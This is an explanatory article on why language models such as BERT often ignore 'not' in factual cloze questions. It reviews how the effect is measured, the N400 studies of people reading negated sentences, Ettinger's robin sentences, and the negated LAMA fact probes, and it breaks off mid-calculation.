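# Insensitivity of language models to negation in factual questions

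## What it means for a language model to ignore a negation

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often give the same answer to a factual question and to its negation. Researchers call this insensitivity to negation. The usual illustration is a pair of unfinished sentences, "A robin is a ___" and "A robin is not a ___". Two texts like these, which differ only by a negation such as "not", form a negated pair.

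A competent speaker of English finishes the first sentence with "bird". The second takes a moment longer because almost any noun would make it true. Different people will pick different nouns, but probably ones related to the subject. Kruszewski, Paperno and colleagues observe in *There Is No Logical Negation Here, But There Are Alternatives* that "not" in conversation tends to suggest a small set of alternatives. "This is not a dog" brings other dog-like animals to mind, and hardly ever a skyscraper. So "sparrow" is a likelier ending for the second robin sentence than "skyscraper", although both would make it true. An attentive speaker will not end it with "bird".

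BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, came close to ignoring negation. Ettinger (2019), in *What BERT is not*, found that its two most probable endings for "A robin is not a ___" were "robin" and "bird". Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, report that current commercial models still often repeat their original answer when "not" is added to a question.

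All this assumes that the speaker takes the sentence as a plain statement of fact. Gubelmann and Handschuh (2022) point out in *Context Matters* that people imagine a context of this kind by default, something like a primary school biology lesson. In a different context, such as when looking at an ostrich, someone could properly say "Birds cannot fly".

### From text to probabilities

A language model assigns probabilities to words. More exactly, it works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Lialin, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Life after BERT*, list 30,522 tokens for BERT and 50,257 for GPT-2, an early model from the company OpenAI. For any given text the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, known as a logit. A standard formula, the softmax, then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

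$$p(w) = \frac{e^{\ell(w)}}{\sum_v e^{\ell(v)}}$$

Here $\ell(w)$ is the logit of token $w$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Dividing the probability of token $a$ by that of token $b$ cancels the sum and gives the odds of $a$ over $b$, $p(a)/p(b) = e^{\ell(a)-\ell(b)}$. The difference between two logits therefore determines the odds.

The scores come from training, in which developers feed the model a very large amount of text and gradually adjust its internal weights to make the words that occur in the text more probable. Quanta Magazine's *Chatbots Don’t Know What Stuff Isn’t* compares the result to a phone keyboard that has learned to suggest "morning" after "good". This process does not directly take truth into account. "Bird" becomes probable near "robin" because the two words often appear together, and a "not" between them does little to change that association.

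Models differ in which words they predict. A masked language model, such as BERT, learns to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. Even a full stop after the gap can matter, because it indicates that the missing word ends the sentence. On common-sense fill-in-the-blank items unrelated to negation, Lialin and colleagues found that BERT's top five predictions included the expected word 52.9% of the time with a full stop and 3% without one.

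An autoregressive language model, such as GPT-3, writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word from the words before it. Such a model cannot directly fill a gap in the middle of a sentence, so Lialin and colleagues put each candidate word into the gap, added up the log probabilities of all the words in the sentence, and chose the candidate with the highest total. Ettinger's robin sentences don't have this problem because the blank is at the end, where both kinds of model can predict the missing word.

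An instruction-tuned model, such as ChatGPT, usually begins as an autoregressive one. Developers then train it further to answer questions and follow requests, often using people's ratings of its replies. It still predicts one word after another, but the probabilities now describe how a helpful reply would continue, which may differ from how a web page would. Such a model can also reply "I don't know". According to Quanta Magazine, John Schulman, one of ChatGPT's developers, has credited this ability to human feedback.

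### Why the two halves of a pair are unequal

Most people will complete "A robin is a ___" with the same obvious word, but countless words would make "A robin is not a ___" true. As Pascale Fung, an AI researcher at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, told Quanta Magazine, "You’re not me. You’re not shoes. You’re not an infinite amount of things."

This affects how a model's answers can be marked. In the affirmative sentence, a marker can check whether "bird" comes first. The negated sentence has no one word to check for, which is why Ettinger measured the accuracy of BERT's predictions on the affirmative sentences only. Kletz, Amsili and Candito (2024) add in *The Self-Contained Negation Test Set* that the imbalance puts the model at a disadvantage whenever researchers look only at its most probable word. The probability of a true completion is split among several words,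 while all the probability of the false completion falls on one.

Negating a sentence sometimes changes the kind of word that fits the blank. In *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, Kassner and Schütze (2019) found that models predicted cities for "X was born in ___" and sometimes countries for "X was not born in ___". They thought this natural, since saying which country someone does not come from is more informative than saying which city. For "The capital of X is not ___", the top predictions were words like "listed" and "known". These are reasonable continuations, but they hardly show whether the model would get the fact right.

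A grader can still be sure that if "bird" makes the affirmative sentence true, it makes the negated one false. Most tests of negated facts rely on this in some way.

### Four ways of asking

The loosest form is open completion, in which the model may fill a blank with any word from its vocabulary. A sentence with such a blank is a cloze question, and many ordinary questions can be converted into one. For example, Kassner and Schütze convert "Who wrote 'Dubliners'?" into "___ wrote 'Dubliners'". The model fails if its most probable word makes the sentence false. In Kassner and Schütze's tests of the larger version of BERT, "fly" ranked first for both "Birds can ___" and "Birds cannot ___", with log probabilities of −0.5 and −0.3, so the false completion was slightly more probable than the true one. Some word always ranks first, even when the model has little information, so the model cannot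 decline to answer. Kassner and Schütze note this as a weakness of the form.

A tester can instead offer a choice between two answers, one true and one false, and compare their probabilities. Ettinger's two words for the robin are "bird" and "tree", and the model fails on the negated sentence if "bird" gets the higher probability. The probabilities of other true completions no longer affect the result, but it now depends heavily on how probable "tree" was to begin with. People rarely write that a robin is not a tree, so a model trained on their writing is likely to give "tree" a low probability with or without "not". Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, reduce this problem by using sentences whose negated version has a natural answer, such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a ___", which "mammal" could complete.

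In the third form, the true-or-false verdict, the model labels a complete statement true or false. The two halves of the pair are now equally definite, since anyone who accepts "A robin is a bird" has to reject "A robin is not a bird". A model that gives the same verdict on both has failed, but the failure is easy to miss because one of the verdicts must be right. A model that always answered "true" would score 50% on a balanced set of pairs, so the marker needs to look at both halves together. The wording of the negation matters here too. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), a test of reasoning about probability, found that accuracy on statements with the same meaning differed greatly depending on whether the negation used a prefix or the word "not". A low score may therefore reflect trouble with one way of writing a negation.

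The last form is the open question, such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" It suits instruction-tuned models, which reply in their own words. "Madrid" is a failure, while Paris or any other city is acceptable. Yoon and colleagues state in their marking rules that a question is not defective because it has many valid answers. They separately check that a changed answer is still the right kind of thing, here a city, because a model could otherwise avoid "Madrid" by replying with something irrelevant. More care is needed when the question without the negation has several right answers. If a person has two brothers, a model asked who is not that person's brother could switch from one brother to the other and still be wrong. For a similar reason, Yoon and colleagues kept only the questions with exactly one answer from one of their six sources, a set of puzzles about invented people.

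### Three measures and an invented example

Researchers have scored these tests in three main ways.

True-completion preference is the share of items on which a model gives a true completion a higher probability than a false one. It suits tests that offer a choice between two answers. A model that was insensitive to "not" would score very high on affirmative sentences and very low on negated ones. Its average across both could look like the result of guessing, so the two scores are best reported separately.

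Answer change rate is the share of negated pairs on which the model's top answer differs between the two versions. Researchers can calculate it from the answers alone, which makes it practical for commercial models whose inner workings they cannot inspect. Shivagunde, Lialin and Rumshisky (2023), in *Larger Probes Tell a Different Story*, count every pair, whereas Yoon and colleagues count a pair only if the model answered the original question correctly. Yoon and colleagues also compare answers by meaning, so that a synonym does not count as a change. Kassner and Schütze instead report the percentage of pairs on which the top prediction stays the same.

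Directional shift is the share of negated pairs on which negation raises the odds of the newly correct answer, whether or not that answer wins. Zhou and colleagues write it in terms of logits. If $\Delta(P; a, b)$ is the logit of $a$ minus the logit of $b$ after the text $P$, a pair counts when

$$\Delta(P_-; y_-, y_+) > \Delta(P_+; y_-, y_+)$$

where $P_+$ and $P_-$ are the affirmative and negated texts, and $y_+$ and $y_-$ are their correct answers. The size of the movement makes no difference, so a model whose odds drifted at random would score around 50%.

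An invented example shows how far apart the three can be. Suppose that a model gives these probabilities:

| Sentence | bird | tree | Odds of bird over tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A robin is a ___ | 0.60 | 0.01 | 60 |
| A robin is not a ___ | 0.30 | 0.02 | 15 |

Suppose also that no other word gets more than 0.30 in the negated sentence. The model has clearly reacted to "not", since the probability of "bird" has halved, the probability of "tree" has doubled, and the ratio of the first to the second has fallen from 60 to 15. But its top answer is still "bird", which is now false.

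On true-completion preference, the model passes the affirmative sentence and fails the negated one, because it gives "tree" a probability of 0.02 and "bird" 0.30. On answer change rate, the pair counts as unchanged. On directional shift, it counts as a success, since the odds of "tree" over "bird" have risen fourfold, from 1 in 60 to 1 in 15. In logits, the lead of "bird" has shrunk from about 4.1 to about 2.7, so adding "not" has removed about a third of the lead that must be eliminated before "tree" can rank above "bird". Zhou and colleagues found a similar pattern in real models, which nearly always shifted in the right direction but still ranked the wrong answer first about half the time.

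Words other than "bird" and "tree" hold the remaining 0.68 of the probability in the negated sentence, which the top answer doesn't show. If all of them were true completions, such as "fish", "penguin" and "sparrow", a program that drew its word at random according to these probabilities would finish the sentence truthfully 70% of the time. A program that used the same model but always took the most probable word would get it wrong every time.

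Each of the three measures can mislead on its own. A model can change its answer and still be wrong. When Ettinger added "not" to "A robin is a ___", the larger BERT's prediction changed from "bird" to "robin", which makes the negated sentence false. A model can also be right about a negated sentence without changing its answer, if its original answer was wrong. Lialin and colleagues describe a version of ALBERT, a more compact relative of BERT, that predicted "vegetable" for both "An ant is a ___" and "An ant is not a ___". That model preferred the true completion on 27.8% of negated sentences but changed its top prediction on only 5.5% of pairs. Yoon and colleagues exclude cases like the ant by counting only answers that were originally correct.

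Directional shift has a different weakness, because inserting almost any word will change the probabilities somewhat. Kletz and colleagues faced a similar problem in their test, which counts how often a model stops repeating a verb. They added a control sentence with "very" in place of "not" to see how much of the effect was due to negation.

Different papers use the word "sensitivity" for each of these measures. Ettinger uses it for true-completion preference, Shivagunde and colleagues for answer change rate, and Zhou and colleagues for directional shift. *Language models are not naysayers* (Truong, Baldwin and colleagues, 2023) uses it for a fourth measure, how likely a model is to produce completions known to be wrong. Figures from different papers can therefore look contradictory. On simple category sentences like the robin pair, the larger BERT has a sensitivity to negation of 0% in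 Ettinger's paper and 33.3% in Shivagunde and colleagues' table for the original small test set. Both can be correct, because Ettinger measures whether the model prefers a true word, while Shivagunde and colleagues measure only whether negation changes its top word.

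## Negated sentences in people and in BERT, 1983 to 2019

In 2019, Ettinger adapted the robin sentences from a 1983 University of Florida study of how soon the word "not" affects a reader's expectations. People's earliest measurable reaction to the sentences in that study seemed unaffected by "not", so a language model was likely to fail on them too.

### Measuring what a reader expects

The simplest way to find out which word people expect is a cloze task, in which participants read an unfinished sentence and fill in the word they think comes next. The cloze probability of a word is the proportion of participants who choose it. If 90 out of 100 people finish "The capital of France is ___" with "Paris", its cloze probability is 0.9. Participants usually have no time limit, so they can use everything in the sentence.

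The N400 is a faster and less deliberate measure. Electrodes on the scalp record small voltage changes while a person reads a sentence one word at a time. About 250 milliseconds after a word appears, the voltage starts to become more negative, and it peaks at around 400 milliseconds, hence the name. Marta Kutas and Steven Hillyard first described this response in 1980, using sentences such as "He spread the warm bread with socks". Haase, Spychalska and Werning (2019), in *Investigating the Comprehension of Negated Sentences Employing World Knowledge*, explain that every content word produces an N400, but that words with a low cloze probability tend to produce larger ones. A suitable word in unusually large type does not produce a larger N400, so the response seems to reflect meaning rather than surprise in general.

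The size of the N400 also tends to rise with surprisal, the negative logarithm of a word's probability given the words before it:

$$s(w) = -\log p(w \mid \text{context})$$

Language models produce these probabilities, and researchers had used them to predict the N400 several years before BERT existed. A large N400 in a person corresponds roughly to a low probability in a model.

Cloze probability and the N400 usually agree. Ettinger looked for experiments in which the N400 differed from people's more considered responses, because such experiments show which information is easy to miss when predicting a word. The resulting tests covered negation, common-sense inference, and working out who did what to whom.

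### The 1983 experiment

In *Brain Potentials Related to Stages of Sentence Verification* (1983), Fischler, Bloom and colleagues showed people short sentences in three parts, such as "A sparrow / is not / a vehicle". The participants pressed a button to say whether each sentence was true. True and false sentences were equally common, and sentences were repeated. According to *Dogs Cannot Bark*, a later study of brain responses to negation, the participants had less than a second to decide.

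The design separates two things that normally go together, whether the sentence is true and whether its two nouns are related:

| Sentence | Truth | Nouns | N400 to the last word |
|---|---|---|---|
| A robin is a bird | True | Related | Smaller |
| A robin is a vehicle | False | Unrelated | Larger |
| A robin is not a bird | False | Related | Smaller |
| A robin is not a vehicle | True | Unrelated | Larger |

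The false ending produced the larger N400 in the affirmative sentences, and the true ending did in the sentences with "not", so the response followed the association between the nouns in all four cases. Staab, Urbach and Kutas (2008), in *Negation Processing in Context Is Not (Always) Delayed*, point out that "bird" did not produce a larger N400 after "A robin is not a" than after "A robin is a", as it should have if readers had already used "not" to revise their expectations.

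However, response times depended on both negation and truth, so the participants had not simply skipped "not". This is a common finding. People are quicker to judge an affirmative sentence true than false, but Wang, Sun and colleagues (2021) note in *Verifying Negative Sentences* that people often take longer to judge a negative sentence true than false.

Fischler and colleagues explained both results with a two-stage account, in which the reader first understands the statement without its negation and then denies it. Suppose a reader begins with the provisional answer "true". For "A robin is not a vehicle", the reader first checks "A robin is a vehicle", finds a mismatch and changes the answer to "false". The reader then applies "not" and changes the answer back to "true". "A robin is not a bird" takes less time because the first check finds a match, so the answer changes only once. On this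 account, the N400 reflects the first check.

People's final judgments of negative sentences are mostly right even when they have to be quick. Souza Filho and Hafri (2025), in *Pragmatics mitigates the cost of negation*, asked 75 people to judge a supervisor's comments on a robot that was learning to identify coloured shapes. Accuracy was above 75% in every condition, including true and false negative sentences. True negatives again took longer to judge than false ones when there was no mistake to correct, but the difference was not statistically significant when the negative sentence addressed an error the robot had made.

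That last result fits a different explanation of the 1983 findings, proposed by Staab and colleagues. People normally use negation to deny something that somebody might have supposed. Without context, readers have no such supposition to go on, so they rely on general knowledge, which includes the fact that robins are birds. "Bird" is then about as good a guess after "A robin is not a" as after "A robin is a", while "vehicle" is a poor guess after either. If this is right, the N400 showed that "not" had given readers no reason to expect a different word, rather than that they were slow to process it.

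Staab and colleagues tested this with short stories that did give readers a reason. In one, a passenger named Joe wants something salty and can choose between pretzels and cookies. Readers can therefore predict "pretzels" after "So he bought the ___" and "cookies" after "So he didn't buy the ___". Negation did affect the N400 in these stories, although a comparison of response times suggested that readers needed time for their expectations to change.

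### Negations that someone would say

In *When the Truth Is Not Too Hard to Handle*, Nieuwland and Kuperberg (2008) tested the same idea in a larger study without stories. They wrote 320 sets of four sentences. Each set had an affirmative and a negated version, each with a true and a false ending. Thirty students rated every sentence from 1 to 5, first for truth and then for whether someone might naturally say it in conversation. The researchers kept the 120 sets whose true negated sentences sounded most natural and the 120 whose true negated sentences sounded least natural.

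"With proper equipment, scuba-diving isn't very dangerous" belongs to the natural group, because people might well think scuba-diving is dangerous. "Bulletproof vests aren't very dangerous" belongs to the other group, because hardly anyone would think they are. Students rated the true negated sentences in both groups as clearly true, with averages of 4.52 for the natural group and 4.77 for the other. The average naturalness ratings were 3.90 and 1.93.

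New participants then read the sentences word by word while electrodes recorded their brain responses. The analysis covers 24 people. They did not have to judge whether the sentences were true, but to keep them paying attention, a word sometimes appeared after a sentence and they had to say whether it was related. In the natural sentences, false words produced a larger N400 than true words, and the difference was about the same with and without negation. Readers had evidently taken "isn't" into account within 300 to 450 milliseconds of seeing the critical word.

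In the less natural sentences, false words again produced the larger N400 when there was no negation. But with negation, true and false words both produced large responses, with no reliable difference between them. Fischler and colleagues had found a larger response to the true word in negated sentences. Nieuwland and Kuperberg suggest that the older sentences contained a much stronger contrast in association, since "robin" is closer to "bird" than "bulletproof vests" is to "safe". The task and the amount of repetition also differed, and Nieuwland and Kuperberg did not rule out that people sometimes process negation in two stages.

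Haase and colleagues later reduced the difference in how strongly the two endings were associated with the subject by using two professions, as in "George Clooney is not an actor" and "George Clooney is not a singer". In the affirmative sentences, the false ending produced a larger N400. In the negated sentences, the true ending did, as in 1983, but the difference was not statistically significant. The far-fetched endings in the original experiment may therefore explain part of its pattern.

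Natural sentences may also help for a reason other than their naturalness. Darley, Kent and Kazanina, in *Contextual predictability facilitates processing of negation*, note that a phrase like "with proper equipment" narrows down what the next adjective could be. They showed people a grid of objects, played them a sentence such as "The right side doesn't contain the burger", and tracked the mouse as they moved it towards "true" or "false". All the negations suited the situation, but people moved almost as directly as for affirmative sentences only when the final word was highly predictable. They may have used "not" to predict that word, or they may have kept in mind the object that the sentence would have to deny, which would make its name easier to process without changing what they expected. It is also unclear which of these explanations applies to "dangerous" in the scuba-diving sentence.

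### The same sentences given to BERT

Ettinger took the 18 subject nouns and 9 category names from the 1983 experiment, replacing "bass" with "salmon" because "bass" has other meanings. Each noun appears with one category it belongs to and one it doesn't, both with and without "not", which makes 18 × 2 × 2 = 72 sentences. The test compares the two endings in each case, giving 18 comparisons for the affirmative sentences and 18 for the negated ones.

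Ettinger tested two versions of BERT, BERT-base with 110 million internal weights, or parameters, and BERT-large with 340 million. Ettinger hid the final word of each sentence and put a full stop after the gap to give the models their best chance. Neither model had any extra training for the task.

Both models had the necessary knowledge about categories, since the correct category was among their five most probable words for all 18 affirmative sentences. It ranked first for only 7 of the 18 with BERT-base and 8 with BERT-large, but in every other case the top word repeated the subject, which also made a true sentence, as in "A daisy is a daisy".

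The other 64 items came from 16 sentence sets that Nieuwland and Kuperberg had made available, 8 natural and 8 less natural. Each set gives one affirmative and one negated comparison. Together, the 72 simple items and these 64 are called NEG-136 in the paper published in 2020 and in later work. In the version posted in 2019, Ettinger counted each of the 16 sets as one item and therefore called the collection NEG-88, but the results are the same.

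The table gives the true-completion preference for each group. The counts follow from the published percentages and the number of comparisons.

| Sentences | BERT-base | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|
| Simple, affirmative | 18 of 18 (100%) | 18 of 18 (100%) |
| Simple, negated | 0 of 18 (0%) | 0 of 18 (0%) |
| Natural, affirmative | 5 of 8 (62.5%) | 6 of 8 (75%) |
| Natural, negated | 7 of 8 (87.5%) | 8 of 8 (100%) |
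| Less natural, affirmative | 6 of 8 (75%) | 6 of 8 (75%) |
| Less natural, negated | 0 of 8 (0%) | 0 of 8 (0%) |

On the simple sentences, the two models gave the related category the higher probability every time, whether or not it made the sentence true. Tripling the number of parameters made no difference. The five most probable words from BERT-large show what this looked like:

| Beginning | Without "not" | With "not" |
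|---|---|---|
| A robin is (not) a | bird, robin, person, hunter, pigeon | robin, bird, penguin, man, fly |
| A daisy is (not) a | daisy, rose, flower, berry, tree | daisy, rose, flower, lily, cherry |
| A hammer is (not) a | hammer, tool, weapon, nail, device | hammer, weapon, tool, gun, rock |
| A hammer is (not) an | object, instrument, axe, implement, explosive | object, instrument, axe, animal, artifact |

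These versions of BERT do not distinguish capital letters from lowercase, so the odd completions "person" and "hunter" for the robin probably come from confusing the bird with people called Robin. Adding "not" produces some sensible changes further down the lists, such as "penguin" for the robin and "gun" for the hammer. But the first three words for the daisy are the same with and without "not", and the top completion is false for all four negated sentences.

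The last two rows also show that BERT could use a very short word. Its predictions nearly always began with a vowel after "an" and with a consonant after "a", with exceptions such as "An ant is not a ant". "An" excludes most of the vocabulary as the next word, whereas "not" excludes very little. Ettinger suggests that models trained to predict words may not be equipped to learn what "not" implies, because negation often doesn't indicate any particular next word.

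### What changed with the natural sentences

BERT-large gave the true ending a higher probability than the false one in all eight natural negated sentences and in none of the eight less natural ones. Both groups use the same kind of wording, typically "isn't very" or "aren't very" followed by one of two opposite adjectives, so the grammar cannot explain the difference. Ettinger thought it more likely that statements like the natural ones are more frequent in the training text, and doubted that naturalness itself was responsible.

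The perfect score on the natural negated sentences needs some qualification, because BERT-large got two of the eight affirmative versions wrong. In those two sets it must have ranked the same adjective higher both times, and that adjective was the true one after "isn't". One of the two was almost certainly "A fast food dinner on a first date is very ___", for which *Additional example sentences for Nieuwland & Kuperberg (submitted)* gives the endings "lame" and "romantic". BERT-large's top five words included "romantic" in both versions and "lame" in neither, so it passed the negated item without needing to respond to the negation. In the other six sets the higher-ranked adjective did change, for example from "difficult" to "easy" when "Most smokers find that quitting is very ___" became "isn't very ___".

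On the less natural sentences, both models got two of the eight affirmative versions wrong. A model that ignored "not" would choose the same word in both versions of a sentence, so each error on an affirmative sentence would become a correct answer on the negated one. Each model would then have scored two out of eight on the negated sentences, but both scored zero. In those two sets, adding the negation changed which word the models preferred, but they preferred the false word in both the affirmative and the negated version. "Insensitive" doesn't quite describe that, although two sets are too few to support a firm conclusion.

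The natural group consists of sets whose true negated sentence is something people would say. A program that had learned only what people tend to say, and nothing about how "not" changes the truth of a sentence, would probably do well on that group and badly on the other. So BERT's success on the natural sentences is weak evidence that it understood negation. For the same reason, its 0% accuracy on sentences that nobody would say is weaker evidence of a failure to understand negation than it seems.

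### How far the comparison with people goes

BERT's probabilities closely resemble the N400 results. On the simple sentences, both reflected the association between "robin" and "bird", with or without "not". On the natural sentences, true words produced smaller N400s than false words and had higher probabilities in BERT. The resemblance is weaker for the less natural sentences with a negation, where people's responses to true and false words did not reliably differ but BERT gave the false word a higher probability every time.

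This resemblance does not show that BERT reads as people do. Ettinger states that the tests do not address that question and uses them only to find out what information a model draws on. Some resemblance is expected anyway, since the N400 and a model's probabilities both reflect how predictable a word is, and related words are usually predictable from one another.

The N400 occurs early in a person's response, and the people who showed it in 1983 could still go on to judge the sentence. BERT's probabilities, by contrast, are its final answer to the fill-in-the-blank task, with no later stage at which "not" could take effect. The N400 results therefore don't excuse BERT's errors as a mistake that people also make.

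The test compared BERT's predictions with the facts without asking it to judge whether the sentences were true, as people did in the 1983 experiment. A closer comparison would use the words people write after "A robin is not a ___". Ettinger used cloze probabilities of this kind to define the correct answers in the other two tests, but used truth for negation, as the original experiment had. If Staab and colleagues are right that, without context, readers expect much the same words with and without "not", a high probability for "bird" could be a reasonable prediction even though it makes the sentence false. The result is therefore stronger evidence of what BERT produces than of what it fails to understand.

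The small number of sentences also limits the conclusion. A score of 0 out of 18 is very unlikely to be bad luck, since a model choosing at random would get it about once in 262,000 attempts. But if the 18 nouns were a random sample of similar nouns, the result would still be compatible, at the usual 95% level, with BERT preferring the true ending for up to about 15% of such nouns. For 0 out of 8, the limit is about 31%. The contrast between 8 out of 8 and 0 out of 8 is also too large to attribute to chance, but the gap between 75% and 100% is a difference of only two sentences.

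These calculations overstate the strength of the evidence, because the nouns were not a random sample and all 18 simple comparisons use one sentence pattern. The comparisons give strong evidence about "A robin is not a ___" but very little about other ways of stating or asking for a fact. Ettinger warns that different formulations might give different results, and other researchers later built larger versions of the test. The scores also record only which word received the higher probability, so they don't measure directional shift.

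## Negated fact probes, 2019 to 2020

Ettinger's simple sentences all followed the pattern "A robin is (not) a ___". At about the same time, Kassner and Schütze built a much larger test, with 42,867 negated sentences about birthplaces, companies, languages and many other topics. They were responding to a claim that language models store facts, and adapted the test used to support it.

### The claim that language models store facts

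A knowledge base is a database of facts, each consisting of a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Dante", "born in" and "Florence". Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, asked whether a language model could do the same job. They counted a model as knowing a fact if it could fill in the object, for example by predicting "Florence" for "Dante was born in ___". Their test, LAMA (short for Language Model Analysis), draws on four sources:

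| Source | Content | Facts | Correct top answers from BERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google-RE | Birthplaces, birth dates and places of death from Wikipedia | 5,527 | 10.5% |
| T-REx | 41 relations from Wikidata, a public database of facts | 34,039 | 32.3% |
| ConceptNet | 16 common-sense relations, as in "Ravens can fly" | 11,458 | 19.2% |
| SQuAD | Questions about Wikipedia articles, reworded as cloze questions | 305 | 17.4% |

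For Google-RE and T-REx, the researchers wrote one template per relation, such as "[X] was born in [Y]", and replaced [X] with each subject. Every answer is a single token, and the models predict it from a shared vocabulary of about 21,000 tokens.

Petroni and colleagues compared these scores with those of a program designed to extract facts from text. The program scored 7.6% on Google-RE and 33.8% on T-REx, even though it was given sentences known to contain the answers and helped to match names. BERT-large had no such help. Its accuracy varied widely between relations, and was 74.5% for one-to-one relations, such as the one between a country and its capital, but only 1.4% for birth dates.

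Petroni and colleagues warned that BERT might be getting its answers for the wrong reasons, since it could have learned which names tend to occur together. Negation helps to test this, because a model that relies only on the association between relativity and Einstein will predict "Einstein" for both "The theory of relativity was developed by ___" and "The theory of relativity was not developed by ___". However, predicting "Einstein" for both does not prove that a model relies only on association, since it may have stored the fact and failed only to use the word "not".

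### Negating the templates

Kassner and Schütze added a negation by hand to every template and every SQuAD question. One change to a template could negate a thousand or more sentences, so the 44 templates for Google-RE and T-REx account for 39,566 of the 42,867 sentences, or 92%. The test therefore covers far more facts than Ettinger's, but many of them are negated in the same way. ConceptNet has no templates, so they kept 2,996 sentences that were very short or contained a phrase such as "is a type of", and negated them automatically with a hand-made list of verbs.

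Some of the negated sentences are odd. The *LAMA* page on Hugging Face, a website that hosts datasets, includes the template "[X] is not a legal term in [Y]" and the sentence "To emphasize the 50th anniversary of the Super Bowl the ___ color was not used". Almost any colour except gold would make the second example true. Other researchers later trained models on the negated sentences and turned some of the sentences into a multiple-choice test called NeQA.

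### Comparing two lists of predictions

Kassner and Schütze compared each model's predictions for the original and negated sentences in two ways. Overlap is the percentage of pairs with the same top word in both versions, which is 100% minus the answer change rate. Spearman's rank correlation compares the whole lists of words, ordered from most to least probable:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

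Here $n$ is the number of words and $d_i$ is the number of places that word $i$ moves between the two lists. A value of 1 means the two lists have the same order, 0 means their orders are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. Kassner and Schütze report the correlation as a percentage.

They assumed that a question and its negation should share no correct answers. If so, a high value on either measure means the model has largely ignored the negation.

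But repeating an answer is not a mistake if the original answer was wrong, as with ALBERT's "vegetable" for the ant. BERT-large's original answers were often wrong. For example, its top answer for the birthplace of the composer Francesco Bartolomeo Conti was Rome instead of Florence. On T-REx relations in which many subjects share an answer, BERT-large repeated its top word on 45.0% of pairs but had answered only 34.2% of the original questions correctly. So on at least 10.8% of pairs, it repeated a word that did not match LAMA's answer.

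### Results for five models

Kassner and Schütze tested five models: Transformer-XL, two versions of ELMo trained on different text, BERT-base and BERT-large. Transformer-XL is autoregressive. ELMo averages the predictions of one component that reads forwards and another that reads backwards. In each cell below, the rank correlation comes first and the overlap second, both in per cent.

| Source | BERT-large | BERT-base | ELMo 5.5B | ELMo | Transformer-XL |
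|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google-RE, birthplace | 88.3 / 20.1 | 89.3 / 11.2 | 96.0 / 22.9 | 97.1 / 28.5 | 92.8 / 47.1 |
| Google-RE, birth date | 56.8 / 0.3 | 70.4 / 0.1 | 90.7 / 7.5 | 92.5 / 1.5 | 87.8 / 21.9 |
| Google-RE, place of death | 87.0 / 13.2 | 89.8 / 21.7 | 95.9 / 80.7 | 94.3 / 57.8 | 85.8 / 1.4 |
| T-REx, one-to-one | 47.2 / 22.7 | 71.5 / 35.7 | 93.0 / 56.5 | 95.0 / 28.6 | 89.7 / 88.7 |
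| T-REx, many-to-one | 84.8 / 45.0 | 87.4 / 52.1 | 96.3 / 89.4 | 96.2 / 78.6 | 90.6 / 46.6 |
| T-REx, many-to-many | 88.9 / 54.2 | 91.9 / 58.8 | 96.2 / 80.5 | 95.5 / 71.1 | 92.4 / 44.2 |
| ConceptNet | 88.6 / 31.3 | 89.9 / 34.9 | 96.2 / 53.5 | 96.8 / 63.5 | 91.1 / 32.0 |
| SQuAD | 86.5 / 41.9 | 89.5 / 42.9 | 96.4 / 53.1 | 97.1 / 62.0 | 91.8 / 46.9 |

The rank correlation is above 85% in 35 of the table's 40 cells, and Kassner and Schütze concluded that the models distinguish poorly between affirmative and negated sentences. They also thought that the two measures agreed very well, but the table supports this less clearly. For places of death, Transformer-XL's rankings have a correlation of 85.8%, yet its top word stayed the same on only 1.4% of pairs. In 25 of the 40 cells, the top word changed more than half the time. The evidence that these models ignore negation therefore comes much more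 from the correlation than from the overlap in top words.

A low overlap doesn't show that a model understood the negation. BERT-large's figures for one-to-one relations, 47.2% and 22.7%, are among the lowest in the table, partly because BERT-large switches from cities to words like "listed" in negated sentences about capitals. Kassner and Schütze count that switch as one of the few successes, although it requires no information about which city is the capital.

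Birth dates are an outlier for a different reason. The original template, "[X] (born [Y]).", imitates the opening of a Wikipedia biography, but hardly anyone would write the negated version, "[X] (not born [Y]).". Kassner and Schütze found that the predictions for it were often nonsensical, so BERT-large's low rate of repeating its top answer, just 0.3% of these pairs, is not evidence that it understood the negation.

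### Birds, beagles and Lexus

The table below shows BERT-large's three most probable words for four pairs, with the published log probabilities converted to percentages.

| Cloze question | Original | Negated |
|---|---|---|
| Birds can / cannot ___ | fly 61%, sing 10%, talk 6% | fly 74%, sing 3%, speak 2% |
| A beagle is / is not a type of ___ | dog 90%, animal 2%, pigeon 2% | dog 82%, horse 2%, animal 2% |
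| Platonism is / is not named after ___ | Plato 22%, Aristotle 3%, Locke 0.3% | Plato 79%, Aristotle 8%, Locke 0.3% |
| Lexus is / is not owned by ___ | Toyota 25%, Renault 14%, Nissan 9% | Ferrari 37%, Fiat 25%, BMW 2% |

Negation made "fly" more probable, whereas it shifted the beagle predictions slightly in the right direction. "Horse" entered the top three and "dog" became slightly less probable, so the pair would count as a success on directional shift with "horse" as the true completion. But "dog" was still more than 30 times as probable as "horse".

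BERT-large handled the Lexus example correctly. Its answer, "Ferrari", makes the negated sentence true, and the probability of "Toyota" fell from 25% to no more than about 2%. The low initial probability of "Toyota" does not by itself explain this success, because "Plato" started with a similar probability and negation more than tripled it.

### Are the correlations high anyway?

A reviewer of the paper pointed out that rank correlations between these lists tend to be high and asked whether a high value meant that negation had made no difference. Kassner and Schütze responded by running a control. For each question that BERT-large had answered correctly, such as "Einstein born in ___", they picked another question with the same template and a different answer, such as "Newton born in ___", and calculated the correlation between the two lists. These correlations were generally lower than those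 between affirmative and negated questions, and the difference was statistically significant except for one-to-one relations and birth dates. Changing the subject thus usually altered the list more than adding "not" did, though Kassner and Schütze do not report how much more.

The control shows that the measure can detect a change, but not how low the correlation should be for a model that understands negation. Suppose that a model ranks 21,000 words and responds to "not" by moving the correct answer from first place to last, leaving the others in the same order. Every other word moves up one place, and the formula gives

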